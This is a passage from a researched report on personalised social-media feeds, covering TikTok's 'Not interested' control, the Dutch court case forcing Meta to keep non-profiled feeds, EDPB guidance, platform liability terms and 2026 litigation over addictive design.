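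The feeds adapted quickly. Among those 200 videos, the cooking account got 89 about cooking, while an account that skipped everything got 17. The betting account got 89 about betting and the fitness account got 76 about fitness, compared with three on each topic for the accounts that skipped everything.

The researchers needed several accounts with the same viewing history to compare different reactions fairly. They recorded the messages the app sends TikTok about what an account has watched, then sent the same messages from new accounts. In a test, four of these cloned accounts received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

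In a trial on cooking, the clones then behaved differently for another 200 videos. The shares below combine two accounts for each behaviour.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in their feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The button cut cooking content by 84 per cent, to a level statistically no different from that of an account with no history. These accounts watched each cooking video before marking it, so the button outweighed a signal that TikTok normally treats as interest. In the main experiment, which had five runs on each of three topics, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the fifteen runs, and about as much in the other five.

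TikTok users reach this control by pressing and holding on the video or by opening the "Share" menu, places where few people would look for a way to see less of something. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that many users don't know it exists.

Next, some of the accounts started watching the topic again while their twins kept skipping or marking it. The researchers counted a "relapse" when the account that had resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin over the next 200 videos.

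| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The paper's summary describes topics returning once accounts "cease to indicate disinterest", which sounds worse than what the researchers tested. The accounts had stopped pressing the button and also gone back to watching videos on the topic. A feed that follows a renewed interest in cooking is arguably working as intended. The result is more troubling for someone trying to give up betting, because an evening's lapse can undo many presses of the button. No account stopped pressing the button and simply skipped the videos, so the experiment can't show whether a topic returns without renewed watching. It shows that a topic can return within 200 videos, but not exactly when.

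Many TikTok users complain that the button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues point out that those users and the experiment could both be right. At 4.75 per cent, a person would still see nine or ten cooking videos in every 200, which is a large statistical improvement but far too many for someone avoiding, say, videos about dieting. The accounts also pressed the button on every relevant video they saw, which few people would do. A single press may do much less, since Masood and colleagues found no immediate response to likes and shares in their donated histories.

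The button might work better for real people than it did for the simulated accounts, which never took up a new interest. A person who tires of cooking and starts watching climbing videos would give TikTok something else to show them. The researchers also tested the system at only one point in time, and TikTok can change how much the button counts.

### *Bits of Freedom v Meta*

The dispute over Facebook and Instagram was about whether the setting stayed on. Users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps switched them back to the profiled one whenever they started a new session or moved between sections. To keep the feed without profiling, someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to choose it 3,650 times a year.

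Bits of Freedom sued in September 2025, using a Dutch procedure for urgent cases because a parliamentary election was due on 29 October. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* lists the group's four complaints: the option was hard to find, the apps kept undoing it, users could not make it permanent, and those who chose it got an interface without some essential functions.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38 of the DSA. Meta had to preserve a user's choice of a non-profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section, as Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*. Article 27(3) doesn't specify how long a choice must last, but the court reasoned that choosing this feed takes an active step, so moving to another part of the app is not a deliberate decision to reverse it.

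The court also found that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue", meaning that they eventually give up and accept what the app offers. This made Article 25, the DSA's ban on manipulative interface design, relevant. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* reports that the court regarded the automatic return to the profiled feed as a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people into decisions they wouldn't otherwise make.

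Meta had two weeks to make users' choice persist and to make the option easy to reach on the Facebook home page, in the Reels sections of both services and on the home page of Instagram's Android app. The judge cited Meta's own comments sections as a model, where users can press "For you" or "Latest". The penalty for failing to comply fully was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Meta raised several objections:

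- **The wrong forum.** The company argued that the matter belonged to the European Commission and European regulators, not to courts in individual countries.
- **Too little time.** It called two weeks technically impossible and said that the changes would take at least six to twelve months.
- **No urgency after the vote.** It asked that any order apply only until the election.
- **Changes already made.** When it announced its appeal, it said that it had already made substantial changes, according to Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed*.

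Meta's objection that the Commission, rather than a national court, should decide the question has some force. Courts in 27 countries could order different interfaces under the same law, and the DSA gives the Commission sole power to supervise the extra duties of the largest platforms, including Article 38. But Article 27 also applies to smaller platforms, and a regulator's power to supervise a rule doesn't normally stop people from relying on it in court. Fabbri considers Meta's argument legally unsound. He adds that the Commission had not officially interpreted Article 27(3), so leaving the question to it would have meant waiting indefinitely.

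The objections about timing look weaker when compared with each other. An order that lapsed at the end of October could not have forced changes that needed six months. PONT Data&Privacy's *No immediate updating of Facebook and Instagram timelines for now* reports that Meta soon asked for an extension only until the end of January. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order on 28 October, the day before the election, and gave Meta until 31 December, so the ruling came into force too late for the vote that had made the case urgent.

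On 6 January 2026, about three months after the first ruling, Meta let most users in the Netherlands choose between the profiled feed and posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. About 4 per cent had to wait until mid-March, a delay Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

By the appeal hearing on 26 January, Meta had withdrawn its more fundamental objections. It no longer disputed, in that appeal, that Facebook and Instagram had broken the DSA, although it said it still disagreed and would argue the point in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore dealt mostly with urgency and money when it ruled on 10 March. It held that the case was urgent by its nature, with or without an election, because it concerned a continuing breach and people's freedom to gather information. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million; Bits of Freedom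 had asked for €100 million. The court's reasons for the increase included Meta's finances and the fact that, at €100,000 a day, the company would have reached the old limit of €5 million in 50 days.

The court also rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that Instagram's iPhone app hides the choice behind a small "v" next to "For You", because the judges thought users would recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. Neither court ruled on the complaint about missing functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a demand to it. A company could therefore comply with both orders and still make the non-profiled feed less pleasant to use.

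Meta told Reuters on the day of the ruling that it would keep challenging the decision, and by 21 May it had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reopen the facts. The appeal was still pending when Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) appeared on 26 August. After months of testing, the group wrote that Meta now seemed to be complying with all the orders, though the two were still discussing whether Meta had done so in time.

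Testing had been harder than the group expected. Meta released the changes in stages and showed different versions of the same screen to different people, so a tester who saw the old interface couldn't tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a refusal to comply. The orders protect only Dutch users. Fabbri notes that if Meta wins at the Supreme Court, it may be able to give them the same version as the rest of the EU.

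### What the data protection board expects

The Dutch judges applied the DSA, and the EDPB reached a similar position through the GDPR in guidelines it adopted on 17 September 2026. Under these guidelines, platforms should present the profiled and non-profiled options equally, should not nudge people towards profiling, and should honour their choice. While the non-profiled option is on, a platform should not go on collecting and processing personal data to profile the user.

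The last of these goes further than the orders in the Dutch case, which concerned only the feed that people see. A company could show posts in chronological order and still record every pause and like for use when the user switches back. The board's draft of September 2025 expressly ruled this out. It also said that when people switch several times a day, the platform should not profile them while they are using the non-profiled feed. If someone likes a post in the chronological feed at ten o'clock and another in the profiled feed at five past, only the second like may shape later recommendations. Most companies would have to label each signal with the feed it came from.

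These limits apply only to profiling for recommendations. The company needs a separate legal ground to use the same like to choose advertisements.

The draft also contained a stricter sentence that would have let the largest platforms use a profiled recommender system only after the user had opted in. That sentence does not appear in the summary of the final version, under which platforms should present the options equally.

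Eighteen of the 33 responses to the board's consultation came from companies and business associations. Industry asked the board to acknowledge the benefits of profiling and warned that a restrictive reading of the GDPR would hold back innovation, while civil society groups wanted more caution about large-scale personalisation. The board's consultation report, EDPB (2026), lists the resulting changes. The final text acknowledges that not all recommender systems pose risks. After the board met with the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national DSA regulators, the final text also addresses whether a platform should keep to the non-profiled option until the user actively changes it.

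The guidelines are not binding law, and the board does not enforce the DSA. But national data protection authorities sit on the board and can fine companies under the GDPR, so a platform that ignores the guidelines risks a fine. Equal presentation would be a bigger change for most users than anything the Dutch courts ordered. The courts required Meta to make the alternative easy to find, whereas under the guidelines new users should see both options side by side when they first use the service.

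### Douyin's interest tags

China's approach differs in giving users some control over the profile itself. Its 2022 rules on algorithmic recommendation require services to offer an off switch and to let people choose or delete the tags used to describe them. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart from the same parent company, accordingly lets users manage interest tags.

A tag such as "fishing" shows users a specific inference about them, which European privacy policies rarely do. Users can remove the tag once instead of marking each fishing video "Not interested" as it appears. People who dislike only one part of their personalised feed can correct that part and keep the rest, whereas switching to the feed without profiling means giving up the whole personalised feed.

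Deleting an interest tag may not change what a user sees, because the tag is a summary in words, while a modern ranking model works mainly from the history of what someone has watched. Deleting "fishing" leaves a hundred fishing videos in that history. Unless the company makes the model ignore them, the model may go on predicting that the user will watch the next fishing video. An outsider could test this by cloning accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did, deleting the tag from some of the clones and comparing their feeds.

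Tags can also serve the company, because a person who picks ten interests from a list has given it ten signals. China's internet regulator evidently saw this as a problem. In a campaign against algorithmic abuses announced in November 2024, it told platforms not to force users to select interest tags.

### How many people change anything

Few figures on the use of feed settings are public, though the platforms must have them. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on how people interact with recommender systems, including, according to Fabbri, how often they switch to a non-profiled feed. By then the DSA had applied in full for 18 months.

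The limited evidence suggests that few people use any particular control. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rarely adopted features for limiting unwanted content, because the features were hard to use or didn't work well. Many people never find the relevant page. In the 2019 Pew survey on Facebook's list of advertising interests, 74 per cent of Facebook users had not known that the list existed until the researchers directed them to it. Parental controls are also little used. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that parents had linked about 400,000 teenagers' accounts to its supervision tool, out of roughly 20 million American teenagers on Snapchat. That is 2 per cent, although it is harder to get people to use a tool that needs a parent and a teenager to agree than a switch in a menu.

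The numbers are much higher in surveys that cover any attempt to influence a feed. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2023, more than half of respondents said that they had tried to change what they saw by following or unfollowing accounts, muting, blocking or adjusting settings. People do want some influence, but the question covers both unfollowing an account, which is easy, and changing a setting that is hard to find.

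Low use of a setting doesn't show that people are content with the default, because many more people refuse when a company has to ask. Until 2021, iPhone users who objected to being tracked across other companies' apps and websites had to find a setting and switch tracking off. Apple then began requiring apps to ask permission first, and a year later the analytics firm Flurry estimated that about a quarter of people agreed. Fewer people would probably refuse a profiled feed than refuse tracking for advertisements, because many enjoy personalised feeds.

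Meta could provide a more direct comparison. Since January 2026, most of its Dutch users have had a chronological feed that is easy to reach and stays on, while its users in Belgium have had the older design. If the Dutch use the chronological feed much more, the older design was discouraging people from using it. If they don't, Meta will have a better argument that most people prefer the profiled feed, although neither group has yet been shown the two options side by side at sign-up.

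## What the terms of service say about liability for harm

Even with settings, users must do much of the work of avoiding unwanted posts themselves. Someone whose feed still harms them may check the terms of service to see who is responsible. Companies use these terms mainly to limit their liability. The limits cover almost every kind of loss, but many would not bind a European consumer. In March 2026 an American jury awarded $6 million against two companies whose terms capped liability at $100 and $500.

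### Six contracts

All six companies below provide their service "as is", which means they promise nothing about how well or safely it will work beyond what the law requires. All six also disclaim responsibility for other people's material. Their terms differ on money, courts and which company European users deal with.

| Service | The most an American user can recover | Where an American user must take a dispute | Contracting company for EU users |
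|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $100, or 12 months' payments if higher | Federal court in Northern California or state court in San Mateo County | Meta Platforms Ireland |
| YouTube | $500, or what YouTube paid the user in 12 months if higher | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Google Ireland |
| TikTok | $100, or 12 months' payments if higher | Federal or state court in the Los Angeles area | TikTok Technology, Ireland |
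| X | $100, or six months' payments if higher | Courts in Texas, with arbitration as a fallback | X Internet Unlimited Company, Ireland |
| Snapchat | $100, or 12 months' payments if higher | Individual arbitration, with few exceptions | Snap Group, UK |
| Spotify | $30, or 12 months' payments if higher | Individual arbitration, with few exceptions | Spotify AB, Sweden |

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, contains its American terms of January 2026. TikTok's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 15 July, kept the same cap on liability, courts and deadline, and added the loss of an account to the things TikTok will not pay for. In YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), the cap can rise with what YouTube has paid the user, which helps successful video makers, but it is $500 for someone who only watches.

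Meta has separate terms for Instagram and more than one version of its Facebook terms. ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap* quotes the clause capping liability at $100. Another version, Meta's *Terms of Service*, gives no dollar figure and lets consumers sue in their own country. ConductAtlas logged Meta switching between these clauses several times in 2026, but it more likely captured versions for different countries.

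X has changed its dispute rules the most. ABA Journal's *Your lawsuit against X is required to be filed in Texas* reported the Texas clause when it was new. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's 2026 terms extend the clause to pending disputes, restrict class actions, and give users one year to bring federal claims and two years to bring state claims. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, if a court refuses to enforce the Texas clause, users outside Europe must go to arbitration before a retired federal judge in the same Texas county.

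Recommendations get little space in these contracts. YouTube's American terms mention them only by saying that people can "discover" videos there. Meta lists the personalised feed first among its services. TikTok names some of the factors behind its choices, including the accounts a user follows, the popularity of videos and "diversity among content". Spotify goes a little further by including the clause on commercial influence that the Auckland team found. None of these four companies acknowledges in its terms that its recommendations might harm someone.

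### A user looks for someone to hold responsible

Lena is a hypothetical 23-year-old American TikTok user recovering from an eating disorder. From January to May, TikTok mostly shows her dieting videos in the evenings. She relapses in June and pays $18,000 for treatment. TikTok keeps some content about disordered eating and body image out of For You feeds, but the videos Lena sees are ordinary recipes and weigh-ins that break no rule.

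TikTok's terms of service do not guarantee that the service will be "safe, secure, and free from errors", so a user who is harmed cannot easily claim that the company broke a contractual promise to protect them. The company also writes in the terms that it wants TikTok to be a safe place, but a court would probably treat that as an aim, not a binding promise.

She next reads that users are "solely responsible" for their content, which directs her to the people who made the videos. There are hundreds of them, each posted something lawful, and none decided that she should see forty such videos in a week. Her complaint is about how the videos were selected, but the liability clause mentions only content, errors and other people's conduct.

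TikTok also lists "personal injury" among the losses it will not pay for. Even if a court set that exclusion aside, the liability cap would still apply. Lena has spent $35 on virtual coins, so she could recover at most $100, about 0.5 per cent of her medical bill.

Another clause requires Lena to cover TikTok's losses and legal costs from claims "arising out of or relating to your use of the Platform". Taken literally, this could make her pay for TikTok's defence against her own lawsuit. California courts generally read such clauses as covering only claims by third parties, but Lena could not learn that from the contract.

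Before suing, she must notify TikTok and give it up to 60 days to respond. She must also sue within a year of the events behind her case, a rule that suits a single accident better than a harm that builds up over months. By March, TikTok could argue that she is too late to complain about the videos she saw in January and February. TikTok would apply the same terms to her even if she had watched without an account.

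Most of these limits apply only as far as the law permits. This qualification protects the company more than the reader, who would need to know the law to work out which limits still apply. In a 2019 experiment by the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin, tenants who read a lease with unenforceable terms were much more likely to accept costs that the law put on the landlord. Lena might likewise close the page and pay her bill.

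### What survives in Europe

If Lena lived in Lyon, several of these clauses would probably not bind her. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex of terms that may be unfair includes limits on a company's liability for death or personal injury caused by its own acts or omissions, and terms that hinder consumers from going to court. Separate EU rules let consumers sue where they live.

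Twitter argued in France that consumer protection law did not apply to a free service. The Paris regional court rejected this argument in 2018 because users supply data with commercial value, and it struck down more than 250 clauses. In 2019, under pressure from the European Commission and national consumer authorities, Facebook rewrote its European terms and accepted responsibility for its own negligence. BEUC's *TikTok without filters* (2021) examined TikTok's contract terms and other practices. Fortune (2021) covered the resulting complaints, which called the terms "unclear" and "ambiguous".

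Even with the clause struck out, Lena would still need a ground for compensation. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage, financial or otherwise, caused by a breach of that law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the person must show that the breach caused damage, although the damage need not reach any level of seriousness. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

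These claims can succeed against platforms. In July 2025 the regional court in Leipzig awarded a Facebook user €5,000 because Meta had collected data about their activity on other websites and apps. It was a first-instance ruling, but the award far exceeded the $100 limit in Meta's American terms. Lena's claim would be harder. She might argue that TikTok had profiled her health without valid consent, but she would first have to establish what it had inferred about her, and privacy policies rarely disclose that.

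Article 54 of the DSA gives users a similar right to seek compensation for loss caused by a breach of that law. National courts decide how users must prove the loss and its cause. If TikTok had failed to explain its main ranking parameters as Article 27 requires, Lena might prove the breach quite easily but fail to show that a better explanation would have kept her well.

The duties of very large platforms fit her case better. Articles 34 and 35, as summarised by the law firm Slaughter and May, require these platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to people's physical and mental wellbeing, for example by changing the recommender system. In many countries it is still unclear whether an individual can claim damages for a breach of duties designed to protect the public at large. A Commission decision would help, since national courts may not contradict one. In February 2026 the Commission's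 case against TikTok had reached only preliminary findings, which the company called "categorically false", according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

The DSA also gives platforms a defence. Under Article 6, a company that stores other people's material is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it does know. The Court of Justice held in 2011 that eBay could lose this protection if it played an active role, for example by promoting particular offers. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the court held that automated recommendations alone do not show that a company knows about specific illegal videos.

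This exemption may matter little to Lena, because it concerns illegal content and her videos were legal. It also does not excuse a company from its own duties. In December 2025 the court ruled, in a Romanian case about a classified advertisements website, that the operator could not use the exemption to avoid its obligations under the GDPR. If a claim rests on what TikTok did with Lena's data, the fact that somebody else made the videos is not a defence.

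### Whose speech is a recommendation?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 strongly protects platforms by forbidding courts to treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Users cannot sue TikTok for hosting a harmful video, but courts disagree about whether they can sue it for recommending one.

In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that Facebook's recommendations were part of publishing, so Section 230 protected them. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 2023, in a case about YouTube and terrorist videos. In August 2024 an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled the other way in the case of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended videos of people choking themselves as a challenge. The court reasoned that TikTok's selection of videos was the company's own expression,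 which Section 230 does not protect.

The companies themselves assert the premise of that ruling. In a November 2025 complaint, Meta (2025) argued that its decisions about what its feeds display and in what order are "expressive choices" protected by the First Amendment. Meta tells users in its terms that it does "not control or direct what people and others do or say". The two statements are compatible because choosing posts is different from writing them, but Lena's complaint is about how posts are chosen.

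Meta can reasonably reply that a newspaper's choice of letters to print is both the newspaper's own expression and publishing, the activity that Section 230 was written to protect. A federal appeals court in Virginia took a similar view in February 2025, when it rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the gunman in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. Until the Supreme Court decides the question, the strength of Lena's claim depends partly on where she can sue, and the terms restrict her to California.

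Section 230 gives companies less protection against claims that they broke their own promises. In 2024 the appeals court that covers California let a claim proceed that Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, had broken its promise to unmask bullies, but it blocked claims that the app was defective. In *Calise v. Meta*, the same court allowed Facebook users to pursue contract claims over scam advertisements because those claims rested on what Meta had promised to do. *Calise* was back on appeal in 2026, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026) cites California's rules that a contract's words have their ordinary meaning and that its clauses must be read together.

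These rulings give companies a legal reason to keep their explanations vague. If TikTok told users that it never shows dieting videos to people who have searched for help with an eating disorder, Lena could sue over that statement. She has very little basis for suing over the phrase "more relevant and enjoyable".

American law limits the cap's effect. California does not let companies use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court confirmed that this rule applies to caps on damages as well as to complete exclusions. A cap is more likely to hold up against a claim of ordinary negligence. Arbitration clauses are harder to challenge, since federal law favours them and the US Supreme Court has upheld terms that make people arbitrate individually. Lawyers rarely take on an individual hearing over a few thousand dollars, and it produces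 no public ruling that other users can cite. Minors can often disown contracts they accepted, which is one reason so much of the litigation concerns people who joined as children.

### What the juries decided in 2026

Thousands of plaintiffs, including families, school districts and states, have sued the largest platforms, arguing that the companies designed their services to be addictive. Their lawyers try to avoid Section 230 by challenging the design of the services instead of the posts.

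Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in California, ruled in November 2023 that Section 230 blocked claims about endless feeds and engagement-driven recommendation algorithms, but not claims about weak parental controls or age checks. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the companies should have warned people about known risks. Under that ruling, a company might not be liable for running a recommender system but still be liable for failing to warn people about risks it knew of.

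The first personal injury case to reach a jury was tried in Los Angeles state court. The plaintiff, K.G.M., was 20 and had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled before trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and had failed to warn adequately of the dangers to minors. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

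The judge had told jurors not to hold the companies liable for what other people posted. The jurors therefore held them liable for their own conduct, including their failure to warn, which "as is" clauses and disclaimers about users' content do little to address. But the jury did not have to decide what an adequate warning would have been, so the verdict contains no wording for companies to adopt. Google said it would appeal, and Meta disputed the outcome.

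A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was more directly about disclosure, since the state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. But it concerned Meta's general statements about safety, not its explanations of how it ranks posts. Meta said it would appeal.

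The states' joint 2023 lawsuit, which included the allegations about goals for time spent, came close to trial in August. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026) reports that an appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and refused to stop the trial, which was due to start that week. On 26 August the parties announced a proposed $17 billion settlement, which still needed court approval. According to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta would also have to make fundamental changes to Instagram and Facebook within months. The settlement is not a finding that the states were right, but its size suggests that Meta may have doubted it would win.

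States haven't agreed to the terms of service, so the terms' liability caps, deadlines and choices of court don't bind them. Snap instead asked Nevada's Supreme Court to keep the state's case over harm to children out of Nevada courts. In *Attorney General Ford Wins Major Court Victory*, the Nevada Attorney General reports that Snap lost, so the case can go ahead there. An individual adult like Lena is in a much weaker position than a state, and so far none of the large awards has gone to someone like her.

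### The companies' defence

Platforms host other people's speech, most of it harmless. If they had to pay damages whenever a lawful video upset a vulnerable viewer, they would have a strong incentive to hide anything on difficult subjects, including videos by people who had recovered from an eating disorder. This is the best argument for Section 230, and it also covers recommendations, because few people would find those videos if platforms didn't recommend them.

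The companies also dispute causation. In Los Angeles, Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s difficult home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it was a streaming service, not social media. Studies of teenagers often find only small average links between social media use and poor mental health, which is compatible with serious harm to a few people but makes any individual case hard to prove. A plaintiff suing over a missing warning must also show that a warning would have changed what they or their parents did. A jury could reasonably doubt that, given how few people use the controls they already have.

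Liability caps are common in free services, including those that don't sell advertising. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, limits its liability to $1,000. A free platform with three billion users would owe $30 billion if one user in a thousand won $10,000, and it could not cover the cost by charging the others more. Linking compensation to what people paid makes more sense for a day's outage or a lost playlist than for an injury. European law separates the two for that reason, while TikTok's American terms apply the same $100 cap to both.

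## What users are told about the risks of personalised feeds

The Los Angeles jurors faulted Meta and YouTube for not warning minors adequately, yet the largest platforms already describe the risks of their services in annual reports required by EU law. In its report, TikTok acknowledges risks that it leaves out of its guide to the For You feed.

### Risks on the pages users see

Researchers and regulators worry mainly about five risks of personalised feeds: compulsive use, repeated exposure to harmful material, a narrowing range of information, inferences about sensitive personal matters, and manipulation. Platforms usually tell users about safeguards without saying which risk each one is meant to reduce.

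In its guide to the For You feed, TikTok explains that it checks whether consecutive videos are too alike, for example because they use the same sound, and replaces some of them. It says this is to help people "explore and discover different types of content". Most readers would take this as a protection against boredom. The guide mentions time only as something the system predicts, such as whether a user will finish a video. It also lists "content neutrality" among TikTok's aims but does not mention that staff can push chosen videos into people's feeds.

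TikTok was more candid in its newsroom, where *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) acknowledged that some videos can "inadvertently reinforce a negative personal experience", such as a breakup video shown to someone whose relationship has just ended. The company also said it was trying not to recommend long runs of videos on topics such as extreme dieting and sadness. When TikTok later introduced its reset button, Grover and Wang, two of its product heads, offered it to people whose recommendations "no longer feel relevant".

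TikTok's clearest statement of the risk is in a rule for creators. Scripps News reported in 2024 that creators could temporarily lose their place in For You feeds if they kept posting material that was "fine if seen occasionally but problematic if viewed in clusters". That describes the danger well, but TikTok presented it to creators as a reason they might lose reach, although viewers are the ones at risk.

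Instagram's page for parents describes Teen Accounts, which have stricter settings by default. Meta promises that teenagers will see posts similar to what they would see in an age-appropriate film, and that they can't leave this setting without a parent's permission. Meta also reports that 94 per cent of the American parents in a survey it commissioned found Teen Accounts helpful. A film-style rating judges each post separately, so it does little to stop a feed from showing too many acceptable posts on one theme.

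Companies mostly address sensitive inferences by stating which uses are permitted. Meta promises not to use conversations about health or religion for advertising, which suggests that it sees a danger in doing so, but it does not tell users what the danger is.

No EU rule plainly requires platforms to warn users about the risks of personalised feeds. Article 27 of the DSA covers how the ranking works, but not how it may affect people. The GDPR's preamble says that people should be made aware of the risks of processing their data, but Article 13, which lists the information companies must provide, has no general item for risks. It does require companies to explain the likely consequences of certain automated decisions, but these will rarely include the order of a feed. Under Article 35 of the DSA, a very large platform may choose to give users more information as one of several measures to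 reduce a risk.

### What TikTok tells the regulator

Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess four groups of systemic risks: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and harm to public health and minors. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects these risks. They must also publish the resulting reports, though they may remove confidential information.

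The law firm Slaughter and May has described this arrangement as relying on "self-incrimination", because companies have to tell the Commission why their services are dangerous and the Commission then decides whether they have done enough. California passed a similar law that would have made companies report on how their services might harm children, but in August 2024 a federal appeals court found that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

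In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) went through TikTok's 2025 report section by section. TikTok groups three of its wellbeing risks under the heading "Online Engagement Risks". The table shows them alongside TikTok's guide to the feed.

| Risk | What TikTok tells the Commission | What TikTok tells users in its guide |
|---|---|---|
| Extended use | Recommender systems may contribute to it, and it may harm the wellbeing of minors and adults | Nothing about long use; the feed should be "inspiring, enriching and joyful" |
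| "Concentrated Content" | Recommendations may narrow what people see, and repeated viewing may harm wellbeing even if every video follows the rules | Similar videos make way for others, for variety |
| Social comparison | A possible source of harm to minors and adults | Nothing |

TikTok has used nearly the same sentence with users and with the Commission. Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young Peoples Mental Health* (2025) quotes the company's 2024 report to the Commission, in which TikTok wrote that some concentrated content "may cause harm by inadvertently reinforcing a negative personal experience". The phrase about negative experiences comes from the 2021 newsroom post. For the report, TikTok added "may cause harm" and replaced the example of a breakup video with extreme dieting and body image, which it linked to the mental wellbeing of younger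 users.

TikTok discloses these risks in a report that anyone can download, but a teenager or parent would have to know that the report exists and then find the relevant pages. Even in the report, TikTok tends to attribute the problem to its users. For example, it says that risks to adults come from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform".

The report also gives little evidence. TikTok rates all its online engagement risks together, as medium-high in severity, "likely" in probability and medium in the risk that remains after its safeguards. To support the last rating, it cites how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these removals can't show whether the main safeguard works. That safeguard, TikTok's "dispersion" models, is meant to break up runs of similar videos that don't break the rules, so the number of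 removals doesn't indicate whether someone is still getting a fifth sad video in a row. The report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates either.

TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out keywords or hashtags by March 2025. That is under 2 per cent of the roughly 160 million monthly EU users it reported at about that time. The figure does not show whether the filters kept anything out.

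Meta organises its reports differently, by 22 "problem areas", such as bullying and restricted goods, around which it has built its internal teams. This makes it easy to see who deals with what, but hard to trace a harm back to a product feature. According to Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, the first-round reports for Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, although the two services have quite different users.

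### What the companies had measured

Documents released through American lawsuits are far more specific than the companies' EU reports. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the two. TikTok staff classified more than six hours of use a day as "objective harmful usage". They found that 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15, and 25 per cent of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. An internal strategy paper described compulsive use as "rampant". The EU reports contain little data of this kind.

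The documents also cast doubt on the safeguards that TikTok describes to the Commission. Its leaders approved screen-time tools on the condition that they reduce use by no more than about 5 per cent. The most active tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a day in the app, so the limit allowed a reduction of about 12 minutes a day for them. One employee warned in a comment that less use by these users "could also lead to revenue loss". Meta staff correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not turn on an optional reminder to take a break.

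Much of this material comes from the plaintiffs' own filings and expert reports, and the companies argue that they have not yet had a full chance to present their evidence. Many of the figures are undated, and some look wrong. According to one expert report, about 13 per cent of TikTok's American minors, or nearly 9 million people, use the app for more than three and a half hours a day. That would mean about 69 million American minors use TikTok, which is close to the country's entire under-18 population, so the count or the percentage probably describes a different group. The limit on how far the tools could cut use is better supported, because the court file includes a screenshot of the internal document.

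Chapman and Steinberg found much less about recommendations. The documents released about TikTok mostly concern time spent, notifications and controls, so the public still can't see how the company tested the effects of the For You feed.

### The Commission's preliminary findings

The Commission has accused TikTok twice and Meta once of assessing these risks badly. All three findings are preliminary. The companies may examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services before any final decision. If the Commission confirms a finding, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

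| Finding | Fault in the risk assessment | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, addictive design, 6 February 2026 | Did not adequately assess infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations; disregarded minors' night-time use and how often people open the app | Infinite scroll switched off over time, effective screen-time breaks, an adapted recommender system |
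| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design, 10 July 2026 | Did not consider the effect of certain features; disregarded information about minors' night-time use | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, a less "engagement-oriented" recommender system |
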